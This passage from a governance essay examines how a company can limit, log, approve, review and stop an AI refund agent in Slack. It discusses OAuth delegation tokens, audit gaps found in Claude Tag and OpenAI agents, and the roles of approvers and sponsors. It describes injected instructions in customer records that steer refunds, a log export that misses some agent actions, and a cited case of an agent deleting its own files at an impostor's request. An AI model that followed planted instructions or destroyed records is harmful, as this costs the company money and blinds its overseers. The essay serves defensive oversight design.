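maximum loss = min(n × r × m, 30 × D)

With these figures, the limits on individual refunds allow 200 × 1 × $50 = $10,000, and the daily total allows 30 × $200 = $6,000, so the company could lose at most $6,000. A persuasive caller or an instruction hidden in a customer's record may get the agent to pay undeserved refunds, but not more than that total.

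The calculation holds only if the agent has no other way to issue refunds and no permission to edit the list of accounts. The tool must also check the daily total and record the refund in a single step. Otherwise, if the total is $160 and two $40 requests arrive together, both could pass.

Limits on totals matter because a check applied to each action separately will approve a thousand small refunds as readily as one. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list such limits among the main gaps in current methods for controlling agents. But a caller who obtains $200 of undeserved refunds in the morning can use up the day's limit, leaving nothing for genuine complaints in the afternoon.

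The company could limit the analyst further by borrowing Hardy's idea of a capability. The analyst may read support tickets, so the company could require every refund request to link to one. Software outside the model would check that the analyst can open that ticket, find the charge it concerns and give the refund tool a single-use reference that works only for that charge. The analyst's permission would determine which case the agent works on, while the agent's own permission would let it issue the refund. The analyst couldn't use a friend's charge number to get a refund without a ticket about that charge. An instruction in a customer's record could still influence whether the agent refunds the charge linked to the ticket, but couldn't make it refund a different one.

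A dishonest analyst could ask the friend to file a complaint. The tool can block refunds on the analyst's own customer account if it receives Slack's permanent user ID by a route the model can't change, but it can't identify the analyst's friends.

### Restricting replies to their audience

None of those limits stops the agent from telling the analyst what it read. The simplest protection is for the tool to return very little. It can look up the customer's record itself and report only whether it made the refund, so the model never has the customer's address to disclose.

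Even a short refusal can reveal information if the tool's reasons vary, because an analyst could try one charge after another and learn which customers had already complained that month. Giving the same refusal every time would hide this, but an honest analyst wouldn't know what to tell the customer. A reasonable compromise is to give the full reason only for charges with a ticket the analyst is allowed to open.

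Some questions require more information. If the head of support asks about a customer in a shared channel, the agent needs to read the record, and everyone in the channel can read the reply. Let P be the set of people who can see the reply, and R(p) the set of records that person p may read. A reply is safe to post only if the agent draws it from records in

⋂ R(p), for every p in P

which means the records that all of them may read. If the analyst is in the channel, no customer record qualifies. The software can then send the answer to the head of support privately instead of posting it. This is less restrictive than limiting the agent's actions to what everyone present may do, because the head of support still gets the answer.

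The software has to apply this rule when it gives records to the model. Once a record is in the conversation, the model can reveal it through paraphrases or hints that Harness-MU's search for protected text might miss. A reply that was safe to post may also reach someone who shouldn't see it later, because a colleague who joins a Slack channel next month can usually scroll back to today's messages.

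### Separate memory, with shared warnings

An agent's memory can carry information past all these controls. If the agent answers the head of support privately and then saves the answer in a memory that it uses with everyone, the analyst may get it the following week. The software should store each memory with the same access restrictions as the records it came from, and load only the memories that the current audience may see. Separating the memories of private and public channels, as Claude Tag does, achieves part of this, but one employee's information may still reach another when both use public channels.

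Separate memory also reduces the harm from planted text. A false fact that the analyst gets the agent to save would affect only the analyst's later conversations, or those of people in the same channel. But useful facts no longer spread either, so each team would have to tell the agent separately that the payment system is down on Sunday mornings.

The impostor on Discord benefited from separation, however. The agent had identified the false name in one channel but wasn't suspicious when the researcher moved to another. If an agent's memories are strictly separate, a dishonest caller who is caught in one conversation can try again in the next. The software around the model should therefore keep a shared record of callers' verified identities and of any identities the company has blocked, and check it before each conversation starts. The refund tool's running totals also have to be shared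 across channels, or the analyst could collect $200 a day in each one.

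## Can the record show who asked and who acted?

Limits on refunds reduce what a dishonest caller can get, but some improper refunds will still go through. The company will then want to know who asked for them and whether the agent or a person issued them. How much it can find out depends largely on the account the agent used.

### Three log entries for one refund

Suppose the junior analyst asks for a refund in Slack, and at 14:02 the agent returns $32 to a customer. Suppose also that the analyst has permission to run refund_duplicate, so that the payment system would accept the refund in either name. Its log will contain one of these entries, depending on how the company connected the agent:

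```
Impersonation
14:02  user=analyst  action=refund_duplicate  charge=48213  amount=$32

Service account
14:02  user=refund-agent  action=refund_duplicate  charge=48213  amount=$32

Delegation
14:02  user=analyst  actor=refund-agent  action=refund_duplicate  charge=48213  amount=$32
```

The impersonation entry shows only that someone or something used the analyst's access. It would be identical if the analyst had logged in to the payment system and issued the refund by hand. An analyst can't use it to show that the agent chose the wrong charge, nor can an investigator use it to catch an analyst who issued the refund and blamed the agent. Such entries are common, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services. The system that gave the agent its access may have a better record,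 but Jones and colleagues don't require any part of an identity system to have any indication that impersonation is happening.

The service-account entry shows that the refund didn't come through the analyst's own login, but it doesn't show who asked for it. Anyone in the channel could have requested it, or a scheduled task could have started it. If some staff can log in as the service account, which Google Cloud allows, one of them may have issued the refund without the agent. According to an essay O'Reilly published in June 2026, when several agents share a service account, their actions all look the same in the log.

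With the delegation entry, the investigator knows that the agent issued the refund using the analyst's authority, but not whether the analyst asked for this particular refund. The entry would be the same if the analyst had authorised the agent to refund a different charge and the agent had then followed an instruction hidden in a customer's record.

### How a token can name both

The usual way to produce a delegation entry is an extension of OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application use part of someone's access without having their password. The application gets a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. Under the extension, which Jones and colleagues define, software can exchange a token that names only the analyst for one that also names the agent:

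1. The analyst logs in, and the software around the agent receives a token that identifies the analyst.
2. The software sends this to the company's authorisation server as the "subject token", along with an "actor token" that identifies the agent. It also specifies the system it wants to reach and the permission it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens. The analyst's token may include a statement that this agent is allowed to act for the analyst.
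4. The server issues a new token for the payment system. It can be very short-lived, and in one of the standard's examples it lasts a minute.
5. The agent presents the new token, and the payment system can log both names.

Leaving out details such as the expiry time, the new token contains:

```
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "scope": "refund_duplicate",
  "sub": "analyst",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
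}
```

Each line is called a claim. The subject claim, "sub", identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor claim, "act", identifies the agent. If the software leaves out the actor token at step 2, the server can only issue a token for impersonation, not delegation. Even when the software sends both tokens, the company's policy determines whether the server puts both names in the new token.

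Tokens can also record a chain of agents. If the refund agent passes the job to a separate payments agent, the server can issue a token with one actor claim inside another:

```
"sub": "analyst",
"act": {
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the agent now making the request, and the innermost is the one that acted earliest, so an investigator can follow the chain from the payments agent back to the analyst. But the payment system must ignore the earlier actors when it decides whether to allow the refund, because the standard treats them as information only. If the company wants to block refunds that started with a particular agent, it has to do so elsewhere, for example when the authorisation server issues the token.

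South argues that the last system in a chain should be able to verify every step back to the original user. With nested claims, the payment system has to rely on the server that issued the final token to record the earlier steps correctly. That is reasonable inside one company, but harder to justify when one company's agent passes work to another's and the two don't share a server.

### When the receiving system ignores the agent's name

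A payment system that doesn't recognise the actor claim may still accept the token. The token's subject is the analyst, who is allowed to run refund_duplicate, so the system issues the refund and logs the analyst's name. Although the company set up delegation, the log entry is the same one that impersonation would produce. Nothing fails, so the company may not notice until an investigator needs the agent's name. The payment system also can't apply a stricter rule to agents than to people, such as a lower refund limit, because it can't distinguish the agent's request from the analyst's.

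An older payment system may not accept such tokens. South suggests putting a gateway in front of it that reads the token and exchanges it for the simple key the old system accepts. The old system's log then shows only the key's account, and both names are lost unless the gateway records them. The company has to keep the gateway's log for as long as the payment log, with enough detail to match entries between the two.

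Newer systems may also check different places for the agent's name. South's paper mentions two claims that could hold it, and a system that checks only one could miss it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) attributes inconsistent records to the lack of a common format across the kinds of token now in use, and proposes one. That proposal is a draft, and the standards are still changing. By September 2026, a working group of the IETF, which publishes internet standards, had adopted a more general draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and replaced it with a document of its own.

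### The case for authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that any service an agent contacts should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for what it is trying to do. They call this authenticated delegation. In their design, a person logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation token for a limited task. The service can then check the person, the agent and the delegation with the same provider.

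Registration can also give a service information about an agent's limits. South and colleagues describe an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The agent can process only text, but the portal treats the login as the doctor's and provides a patient's file that includes a specialist's video. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor may rely on that diagnosis. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have sent the video to a person for review. The record would also be more accurate, since it wouldn't show the doctor as having opened the whole file.

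South and colleagues also list objections to their proposal. Extra steps may discourage people from using agents, large identity providers may gain more power and more data about users, and smaller organisations may find the system impractical. They reply that even an imperfect system would improve security now. That argument is strongest inside a company, which usually already has a login system and knows who its employees are.

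The objection about personal data matters more when the payment system belongs to another business, because a log of named requests would let that business build a profile of each employee. For this reason, Jones and colleagues allow a token to contain a pseudonym. The company could send "employee 5521" and keep the list of real names itself, so an investigator could identify the analyst but the payment business couldn't.

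### When the agent uses its own authority

In the original version of the example, the agent issues the refund on its own authority, which is neither delegation nor impersonation. Its token therefore names the agent as the subject and has no actor claim. Naming the analyst as the subject would wrongly present the refund as a use of the analyst's authority, and a payment system that checked the analyst's permissions would refuse it. The company needs to record that the analyst asked for the refund, without implying that the analyst had permission to issue it.

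*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a draft from Amazon, proposes separate fields for the agent that performs an action (the "actor") and the person or system that set it off (the "principal"). For the refund, the principal would be the analyst. The draft allows the principal to be missing when an agent operates independently, so the record of a refund from a nightly task might not name a person, even though somebody created the task. The company could fill this gap by logging the task's number and keeping a record of who created or changed it.

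A name alone may not be enough, because the analyst may have asked the agent for twenty things that day. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that ordinary logs typically record that a payment happened without connecting it to the request or approval behind it. They propose that each system involved keep its own records and attach a shared identifier to all of them. With the identifier T-94, the refund would leave a trail like this:

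| System | Record |
|---|---|
| Slack connection | T-94: the analyst asked for a refund of the double charge on ticket 5521 |
| Agent software | T-94: the agent read ticket 5521 and called refund_duplicate for charge 48213 |
| Payment system | T-94: refund-agent refunded $32 on charge 48213 |

An investigator can now trace the refund back to the request. If ticket 5521 was about a different charge, they can also see that the mistake happened between the request and the call to refund_duplicate. Software outside the model has to attach the identifier, as it does with the caller's identity.

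The logs also need to be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that an agent's own records can be useful but can't by themselves prove to an outsider what happened. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, an agent deleted its memory and settings files because an impostor asked it to, and it could have deleted its logs too if they had been stored with those files.

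This proposal is a draft by two people and isn't an adopted standard. It is meant to help reconstruct events afterwards, not to stop a bad refund. It also depends on every system passing the identifier on, which an old payment system may not be able to do.

It is harder to record who asked for an action in a shared conversation, because several people can contribute to the request. If the analyst adds a missed charge to the head of support's request, a field that holds only one requester will omit one of them. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents that work for a group. An identifier that links to the whole conversation is more useful than a single name, because an investigator can then read both messages.

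### What Claude Tag records

Claude Tag links every commit (a saved set of code changes) and pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) to the Slack thread it came from. Someone who finds a faulty change can read in the thread who asked for what. If the thread is in a private channel, an investigator who isn't a member will need to get access first.

Other connected services log the action under the service account. If Claude issues the refund from a channel, the payment system logs Claude's account, and Anthropic doesn't describe any automatic link from that entry to the thread. As of early December 2026, its documentation also states that there is no log that lists every task and who asked for it. An investigator therefore has to combine several records to find out who asked for the refund.

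One of these is an hourly export of Claude's network requests. Pluto Security tested it in July 2026 by having Claude try to reach a website that no rule allowed. The export recorded the blocked request along with the Slack user, channel and thread, so for requests like this it connects the agent's action to the person who asked.

But the export left out traffic from Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code, and from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. When Pluto had Claude create an issue on GitHub, the export showed nothing for that hour or the hours around it. The 14 July version of Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* confirms both exclusions. At that time, a company also had to ask Anthropic to turn the export on.

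By December, Anthropic was warning more broadly that a request can go through without appearing in the export. A missing entry doesn't show that Claude did nothing, whichever kinds of traffic the export now covers. Anthropic recommends also checking the connected service's own log. On the Enterprise plan, a company that has enabled the Compliance API, an interface for retrieving records, can also read transcripts of Claude's sessions. These include the prompts, Claude's replies, and each tool call with its result, so they can supply much of what the export omits.

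Pluto and Anthropic disagree about whether administrators can see who created a scheduled routine. Pluto reported that the administrators' list of routines showed each one's schedule and prompt but not its creator. Anthropic's page from the same month says that the creator's name appears when an administrator opens a routine's details, and the December version says the same. Pluto may have looked only at the list, or Anthropic may have added the name around that time. Either way, administrators should now be able to find the name. Other people in the channel can edit a routine, so its creator may not have written the current instructions.

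Personal connections make the record even harder to follow, because Claude's work through them appears under the user's name. If the analyst lets Claude read a support ticket this way and Claude then issues a refund with the channel's access, the ticket system records the analyst and the payment system records Claude. An investigator who sees only the ticket log might conclude that the analyst read the ticket personally.

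A company can close some of these gaps in its own tools. For example, the software that checks whether the analyst may open a ticket could also attach the analyst's Slack ID, the ticket number and a link to the thread. refund_duplicate could then write all three into the payment log. The entry would still name Claude's account as the issuer of the refund, but anyone reading it could go directly to the request.

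### What OpenAI records

OpenAI describes a more complete central record for its workspace agents. According to its April 2026 overview, the Compliance API provides a trace of every run of every agent. The logs also cover the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, its calls to connected applications, changes to schedules and other triggers, and each time it reads or changes its memory. Pluto found actions such as calls to connected applications missing from Anthropic's export, although Anthropic's transcripts include them.

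OpenAI stores the logs in files that can't be changed afterwards and aims to add 99% of events within 30 minutes. That is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to stop a refund. The system may deliver the same event more than once, so a company that counts refunds has to remove duplicates by event identifier.

The API also provides each agent's full configuration and a log of every change to it. The log matters because an agent's instructions may have changed since it acted. If a colleague raised the refund limit in the morning and restored it in the afternoon, an investigator who read only the current settings would miss the change.

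OpenAI's overview doesn't specify whether the log entry for each application call names the person who asked in Slack. Administrators can see how many different people use each agent, so the system keeps some record of users. A company that relies on these logs should test them by having two employees make the same request and checking whether the entries show who made each one.

Records outside OpenAI's own logs can be misleading. If the head of support connected the refund agent with a personal login, the payment system will record the refund under that person's name alone, even though the analyst requested it and the agent issued it. A dedicated service account would at least identify the agent.

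### Attribution and responsibility

A log can help establish who did what (attribution), but people still have to decide who should answer for it (responsibility). Suppose the records show that the analyst asked for a refund, the agent issued it and the customer wasn't owed the money. The same delegation entry would fit three explanations: the analyst lied about the double charge, the analyst gave the right details but the agent picked the wrong charge, or the customer hid an instruction in the ticket.

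A full transcript could often separate who asked from who acted, because it contains what the analyst wrote and what the agent read before acting. It wouldn't show whether the owner should have tested the agent on tickets with two charges, or whether the company should have let analysts start refunds. To answer those questions, someone has to know what the analyst's job involved, what risks the owner knew about and what the company had told them both to do.

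A company could choose to record some of this information. The O'Reilly essay, whose author is developing a protocol for the purpose, recommends recording why an agent has permission as well as what it may do. Permission to read a financial report and summarise it for the finance chief is different from permission to read the same report and send figures to an outside charting service. If the log contains only the names of the agent and the report, the action is, in the essay's words, "traceable to a system but not to a decision", and an auditor can't tell whether the agent went beyond what someone approved.

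More detailed logs can also lead a company to blame the wrong person. The analyst is the only party in the delegation entry whom the company can discipline, so a manager may start with the analyst even if an administrator's mistake caused the bad refund. The administrator's name doesn't appear in any of the three entries, but it may be in the history of the agent's settings. Investigators should read that history before they blame the person who asked.

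## Who approves, reviews and stops an agent that belongs to no one caller?

A record of who asked for a refund helps only after the agent has paid it. A company can also have someone check a refund before the agent pays it, review the agent's access every few months, and stop the agent when it goes wrong. If an agent inherits one employee's permissions, that employee is the obvious person to do this. An agent with its own permissions may serve fifty people, many of whom have less authority than it does, so the company has to choose someone else.

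### Who can approve a refund

Many agent products pause before a risky step and ask a person to approve it. The junior analyst has read the ticket, so they can confirm that the agent has picked the right charge. But the analyst has no authority to issue refunds, so their approval can't authorize one. Sending the prompt to the analyst also provides no check on the analyst's own actions.

Agno, which makes software for building agents, distinguishes two kinds of approval. The person making the request confirms actions such as sending an email or running a command. Refunds and changes of permissions go to a designated approver, who must be someone else. In Agno's example, a user may ask for a $10,000 refund but shouldn't approve it. A company can require both kinds of approval for one refund, so that the requester confirms the details and the approver decides whether to pay. Agno recommends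 requiring no approval for actions that only read data. That suits an agent that reads only what its caller may read, but not one that can open customer records for anybody.

Mattermost, a workplace chat service, has almost the opposite rule. According to its *Multiplayer Tool Calling*, only the person who started the request can approve a tool call, and the server rejects a click from anyone else, even an administrator. This is because the tool normally runs with that person's identity, so a colleague who approved the call would be using someone else's authority. If the analyst approved a refund under this arrangement, the payment system would still reject it.

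But Mattermost also lets administrators connect some tools through a shared key. The person who asked still approves or rejects the call, but the key determines what the call can do. With a shared payment key, the analyst could pay a customer just by approving the call. The right approver therefore depends on whose authority the action uses. When an agent acts under its own authority, the approver should be someone who could have taken the action personally.

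OpenAI's workspace agents can use either the caller's account or a shared one, so it matters who approves their actions. By default, an agent asks for approval before making a change, but OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whom it asks. The company's security overview requires "human approval" without specifying whose, and *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) says only that the builder can require the agent to ask permission. A more general OpenAI page says that members of company workspaces may see approval prompts when they use connected apps. That suggests the person running the agent gets the prompt in ChatGPT, though the page isn't specifically about agents. If so, a junior employee could approve an action that only the shared account may take. A company should test this with a junior employee's login, in both ChatGPT and Slack, before relying on the default.

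Sometimes nobody is present to approve an agent's action. Another program can start an OpenAI agent, and OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) tells developers to check the approval settings if OpenAI accepts the request but the agent writes nothing. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, asks for confirmation only in live sessions in its web app. Its *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools* notes that behaviour in Slack and Microsoft Teams hasn't changed, so an employee who gets a confirmation prompt in the web app shouldn't expect one in Slack.

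Anthropic's Claude Tag doesn't accept Slack guests' approval of tool or permission requests. This keeps outsiders from authorising the use of the company's accounts, but it doesn't distinguish the analyst from the head of support, since both are full members of the workspace. eesel, which also sells an agent for Slack, lets people forward an approval link, but only a signed-in workspace editor can decide, and that editor may have no authority over refunds. Azure SRE Agent comes closer to the right rule, because an administrator who approves a request lends the agent their own permissions.

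The refund agent needs something similar for large amounts. Suppose a $400 parcel goes missing and the analyst asks for a refund. The company's fixed tools stop at $50, so it adds another tool that can only propose a larger refund:

1. The agent submits a charge, an amount and a reason. Software outside the model adds the analyst's Slack ID and the ticket number.
2. The software sends the proposal to a short list of people who may issue such a refund themselves. It leaves out the analyst and anyone else who contributed to the request.
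3. The approver sees the ticket and the charge, which the software takes directly from the ticket and payment systems, beside the agent's reason.
4. If the approver agrees, the software refunds that amount on that charge. Any change requires a new approval.
5. If nobody answers within a day, the proposal lapses.

The approver needs to see the original ticket because an instruction hidden in a customer's record could affect the agent's summary as easily as its actions. If the head of support makes the request, someone else, perhaps in finance, has to approve it, for the same reason that Clark and Wilson separated ordering from payment. The analyst might try to avoid approval by asking for eight refunds of $50, but the goodwill tool allows each customer only one refund a month.

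### What an approval rate can show

An approver who sees the same prompt all day may stop reading it. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user describes approving the same kind of update to a project-planning database every time and asks for a way to allow it automatically. One person's account doesn't show how often other people accept such prompts, and this user may have been right to accept each one.

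Even a measured acceptance rate would reveal little about how carefully people check. Let g be the share of requests that are improper and c the share of those that the approver catches. If the approver accepts every proper request, then

acceptance rate = 1 − g × c

Suppose 2% of refund requests are improper. An approver who reads nothing accepts 100% of requests, one who catches half of the improper ones accepts 99%, and one who catches them all accepts 98%. These rates are so close that a manager who saw 99% couldn't tell whether the approver was catching many improper requests.

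A company can directly measure what share of improper requests its approvers reject by sending them some that it knows to be improper. The software should block payment on these test requests even if an approver accepts them. Twenty would be enough to expose an approver who accepts everything, but too few to distinguish one who catches 80% from one who catches 90%.

The number of requests matters too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene. The head of support can investigate ten large refunds a month, but would probably skim several hundred small ones. It is better to control the small refunds with fixed limits and have the approver focus on the large ones.

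A company also has to control who can turn approval off. The builder of an OpenAI agent, for example, can do so. If the head of support must approve large refunds, an engineer who edits the agent shouldn't be able to remove that requirement on their own.

### Owners, sponsors and managers

Approving one refund doesn't make anyone answerable for the agent as a whole. For that, Microsoft separates technical control of an agent from responsibility for its purpose:

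| Role | Who can hold it | What they can do | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Individual users, including guests, and programs | Change settings and credentials; add owners and sponsors; disable, delete and re-enable the agent | No |
| Sponsor | Users, including guests, and some kinds of group | Decide whether the agent is still needed; request access for it; disable it | Yes, when someone creates an agent identity or blueprint |
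| Manager | Individual users | Request access for the agent's user account | No |

For the refund agent, an engineer would be the owner and the head of support the sponsor. The engineer can replace a stolen credential without having to decide whether analysts should be able to start refunds. The head of support can make that decision but can't change the agent's settings. A manager is above the agent in the company's reporting structure but has no authority to change or delete it.

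Microsoft's page is inconsistent about what else a sponsor can do. According to one passage, sponsors can only enable and disable agents; according to another, only owners can re-enable them; and a table lists deleting agents among sponsors' powers. Sponsors can disable an agent in all three versions, and that is the most useful power in an emergency. A company that needs sponsors to do more should first test whether they can.

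Microsoft requires every agent to have a sponsor so that someone answers for its business purpose. It allows a program to be an owner because a program can look after credentials, but a program can't take responsibility for whether the company should be paying these refunds. A sponsor's knowledge also helps in an incident. If the agent issues ninety refunds in an hour, the engineer may think it has malfunctioned when the head of support knows that the billing system charged ninety people twice that morning.

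The requirement is easy to meet without much thought. If someone creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft makes the "calling user", the person whose request created the agent, its sponsor. An analyst who uses an app to create a new agent may therefore become its sponsor, but one who only starts a conversation with the refund agent doesn't. As its sponsor, the analyst could then request more access for the new agent, although the company's approvers could refuse. Microsoft exempts users with agent-administrator roles from this default so that they don't end up answering for every agent they set up.

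An agent can have as many as 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. Groups are useful because someone can still disable the agent when the head of support is on holiday or has left. They are much less useful for deciding who should have noticed a problem. If a hundred people get a reminder to review the refund agent, each can reasonably assume that someone else will do it, and the company can't fairly blame any of them if nobody does.

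The company can fix this by naming one person who must complete each review and a small group that can act when that person is away. Microsoft's description doesn't include a lead sponsor, so the company would have to record that name itself. Microsoft allows guests to be sponsors, but the company should avoid choosing one because a contractor may leave when the contract ends.

### Reviewing one account instead of dozens

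If forty support staff use an agent that inherits their permissions, a reviewer has to examine forty people's accounts to find out what it can reach. When the agent has its own permissions, the reviewer can examine its account in each system instead. Anthropic points out that revoking an agent's identity also ends its access everywhere it used that identity, which takes much less effort than auditing its actions across dozens of users' accounts.

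One agent usually has several accounts, as Claude does, and Anthropic also creates a separate identity for each private channel. An administrator can revoke a set of credentials together by deleting the bundle that contains them, but running sessions may keep using a credential for a short time afterwards. The bundle does not include personal connections, because they use employees' own permissions.

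Having one account also makes some reviews harder. The agent's permissions don't show who can use them, so a reviewer needs the list of people in the channel too. When the analyst changes jobs, they can still get refunds through the agent until someone removes them from the channel, even if their own accounts in other systems are closed. If the company instead revokes the agent's payment access to stop one dishonest analyst, no one else can get refunds through the agent either.

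The refund limits need a separate review. The head of support wants customers to get refunds quickly and may prefer a high limit, so finance should have to agree to any increase. Suppose the agent paid $9,000 in goodwill refunds last quarter, and finance checks fifty of them at random and finds four improper. If improper refunds are of typical size, that 8% rate implies a loss of about $720, which finance can compare with the cost of having staff check more refunds. If three of the four came from the same analyst, the limit may be fine, and the remedy is to investigate that analyst or withdraw their right to invoke the agent.

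This review is possible only if the evidence still exists. According to Anthropic, owners of Enterprise organisations that have the setting can have Claude Tag delete sessions and their transcripts after a chosen period of inactivity, as short as 30 days. A company that chose 30 days and reviewed refunds every quarter would lose many of the conversations it needed to read. Agno recommends keeping approval records for the life of the product, while detailed traces of each run are typically kept for 30 to 120 days.

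A reviewer should also be able to see whether someone changed a limit between reviews. When a Claude Tag channel manager edits a channel's instructions, the audit log records that the instructions changed but not the old or new text, so a raised limit would look the same in the log as a corrected spelling mistake. This is another reason to keep the limit in a fixed program, where the company can record each version and require a second person to approve changes.

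### Agents and schedules that outlast people

A sponsor can leave the day after creating an agent. A Microsoft post describes "orphaned" agents, which no longer have a person answering for them, and dormant ones that keep their access long after anyone needs them. It draws on meetings with customers in finance, retail, telecommunications and the public sector, who could see agents appearing, but it was unclear who was accountable for them. The author works in product marketing, and the post promotes Microsoft's tools for finding such agents and assigning new sponsors.

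The post has no figures on how many agents lack a sponsor or how many organisations name one for each agent. It cites a Microsoft study in which 80% of leaders reported that their use of agents had grown over the past year, but that doesn't show how many of those agents have sponsors. A company can get a more useful figure by listing its own agents and asking each sponsor what the agent does and whether it is still needed. It can count an agent as having no sponsor if the person named has left or has never heard of it.

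Under OpenAI's rules, an agent that loses its owner can be left only partly managed. Only the owner can transfer an agent, and only the owner or an administrator can delete one. If the owner of an agent that works in Slack leaves without transferring it, editors could still change what the agent tries to do but not which applications it uses. An administrator would have to step in, and could suspend, unpublish or delete the agent.

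Scheduled tasks are even easier to forget. When Pluto Security had an ordinary channel member request a daily task in one sentence, Claude created it without asking anyone to confirm or approve it. Anthropic's July rules tied such a routine to its creator's membership of the channel, not to their job. A head of support who moved to another department and left #refunds might therefore stop the nightly refunds by accident, but the refunds might continue if that person left the company. Routines set up in a one-to-one message belong to the creator's Claude account, and Anthropic turns them off when the company removes that person from its Claude organisation.

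Removing Claude from a channel doesn't delete the channel's routines. If someone adds Claude back months later, the routines return with it, including any that the company meant to abandon. An owner has to delete them from the list of scheduled work, or someone has to ask Claude in the channel to delete them.

A company could review that organisation-wide list every month and delete any routine that nobody in the channel is willing to answer for. This won't catch every problem, since people may vouch for a routine they have never checked, but it gives the company someone to ask if the routine's creator is gone.

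Expiry dates provide stronger protection for access. Microsoft lets companies give agents access that ends on a set date. The drawback is that useful work may stop if nobody renews the access. If the head of support misses a renewal, customers won't get their refunds that night, but someone will probably notice by morning. Without an expiry date, a forgotten agent can still read customer records, and nobody is likely to notice.

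Sponsors can also fall into renewing permissions without reviewing them. AWS's warning about administrators who add one permission after each refusal applies here, because a sponsor who renews everything also renews permissions from projects that ended long ago. The sponsor should have to give a current reason for each permission. A change to the agent should prompt an earlier review, since a new model or tool may let it use its existing permissions in ways nobody considered when granting them.

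### Stopping the refund agent at night

Suppose a nightly routine pays goodwill refunds for late parcels, and at 2 a.m. it starts paying the wrong customers. The head of support is asleep, and the only person watching #refunds is a support worker. Claude Tag offers several ways to stop it:

| Action | Who can take it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Claude to disable the routine | Anyone in the channel | Claude still accepts new requests |
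| Remove Claude from the channel | A channel member | The routine stays on record, and a member can add Claude back |
| Delete the payment credential for that channel | The channel's manager, on the Enterprise plan | Claude still answers and can use its other tools |
| Turn off Claude's switch for the channel | An owner or Claude Tag administrator | Claude's memory, routines and credentials |
| Delete the bundle that contains the credential | An owner or Claude Tag administrator, or in some cases only an owner | Claude's memory, routines and transcripts |

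The support worker can take either of the first two steps without waking anyone, although a colleague could reverse them. Once an administrator switches Claude off, it stays silent even if someone invites it back.

Some controls restrict Claude less than they appear to. Turning Claude off for all channels doesn't stop it in a channel whose own switch is on, so an administrator who does this might leave Claude running in #refunds. Deleting a channel's settings can leave Claude answering there with the access it gets from the wider workspace. Deleting a credential can even increase Claude's access. If a company gave one channel a read-only key to replace a more powerful workspace key, deleting the read-only key would bring the powerful one back into use.

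The surest way to stop refunds is to disable the agent's account in the payment system. This works even if a session is still using a revoked credential, as long as the payment system checks the account on every request. It would also stop refunds in every other channel that uses the account. The company therefore needs someone on duty at night who can disable the account, but that person doesn't need authority to issue refunds.

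More people should be able to stop an agent than to restart it. Stopping it by mistake makes customers wait a few hours for their money, but restarting it by mistake may send more refunds to the wrong customers. Anyone on the support team could therefore be allowed to stop the agent, while only its sponsor and owner together could restart it, once they knew what had gone wrong. Anthropic's rule that guests can't stop a session is a sensible exception, since a contractor shouldn't be able to interrupt the company's work.

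Stopping the agent won't recover money it has already paid or recall work it has passed to another company's agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent from those in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. In a shared system, the company can stop its own agent but may have to ask a partner to stop theirs, so it should agree in advance whom to call there at night.

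How urgently the company needs a person on call depends on the limits it has set. Goodwill refunds stop at $200 a day, so a fault that began in the evening could cost $200 before midnight and another $200 by morning. A small company might reasonably accept that risk and have nobody on call overnight. It couldn't do the same with an agent that has permission to delete its production database, and even a person on call might respond too late to stop the deletion.

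## Inside the organisation, who is responsible when the agent does harm?

Once someone has stopped the refund agent, the company must decide who is responsible for the wrong refunds. It can't discipline the agent, so any blame must fall on people or on the company as a whole. The agent acted at the request of a junior analyst who had no authority to issue refunds, and the people who gave the agent its authority may have been asleep when it issued them.

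### Six candidates

A fair way to judge the people involved is by what each of them knew or should have known, what they controlled, and what the company had authorised them to decide. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test, taken from a model of blame by the psychologist Malle and others. When nobody intended the harm, a person's blame depends on whether they helped cause it, whether they had an obligation to prevent it and whether they could have prevented it. Authority matters because it usually brings an obligation to prevent harm.

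For the refund agent, the candidates are:

| Candidate | What they are likely to know | What they control | What they have authority to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller (the analyst) | What the ticket says, and whether their own account of it is true | The request | Whether to ask for a refund |
| Builder (an engineer) | How the agent did in tests | Its instructions and tools | How the agent works, within agreed limits |
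| Whoever granted the permissions (an administrator) | What the agent's account can do in the payment system | How broad that access is | Whether the account gets it |
| Sponsor (the head of support) | What refunds are for, and who asks for them | Whether the agent keeps running | Whether the agent should issue refunds at all |
| Approver (for refunds over $50) | The ticket and charge on the screen | One refund | Whether to pay it |
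| Vendor (the company that sells the agent) | The model's general weaknesses | The product, its default settings and its warnings | Nothing about this company's refunds |

The analyst knows the most about the ticket but very little about the agent. The administrator may know that the account can pay $50 at a time, but not that fifty people can now request these payments. In Claude Tag, a colleague who invites the analyst to #refunds also belongs in the administrator's row.

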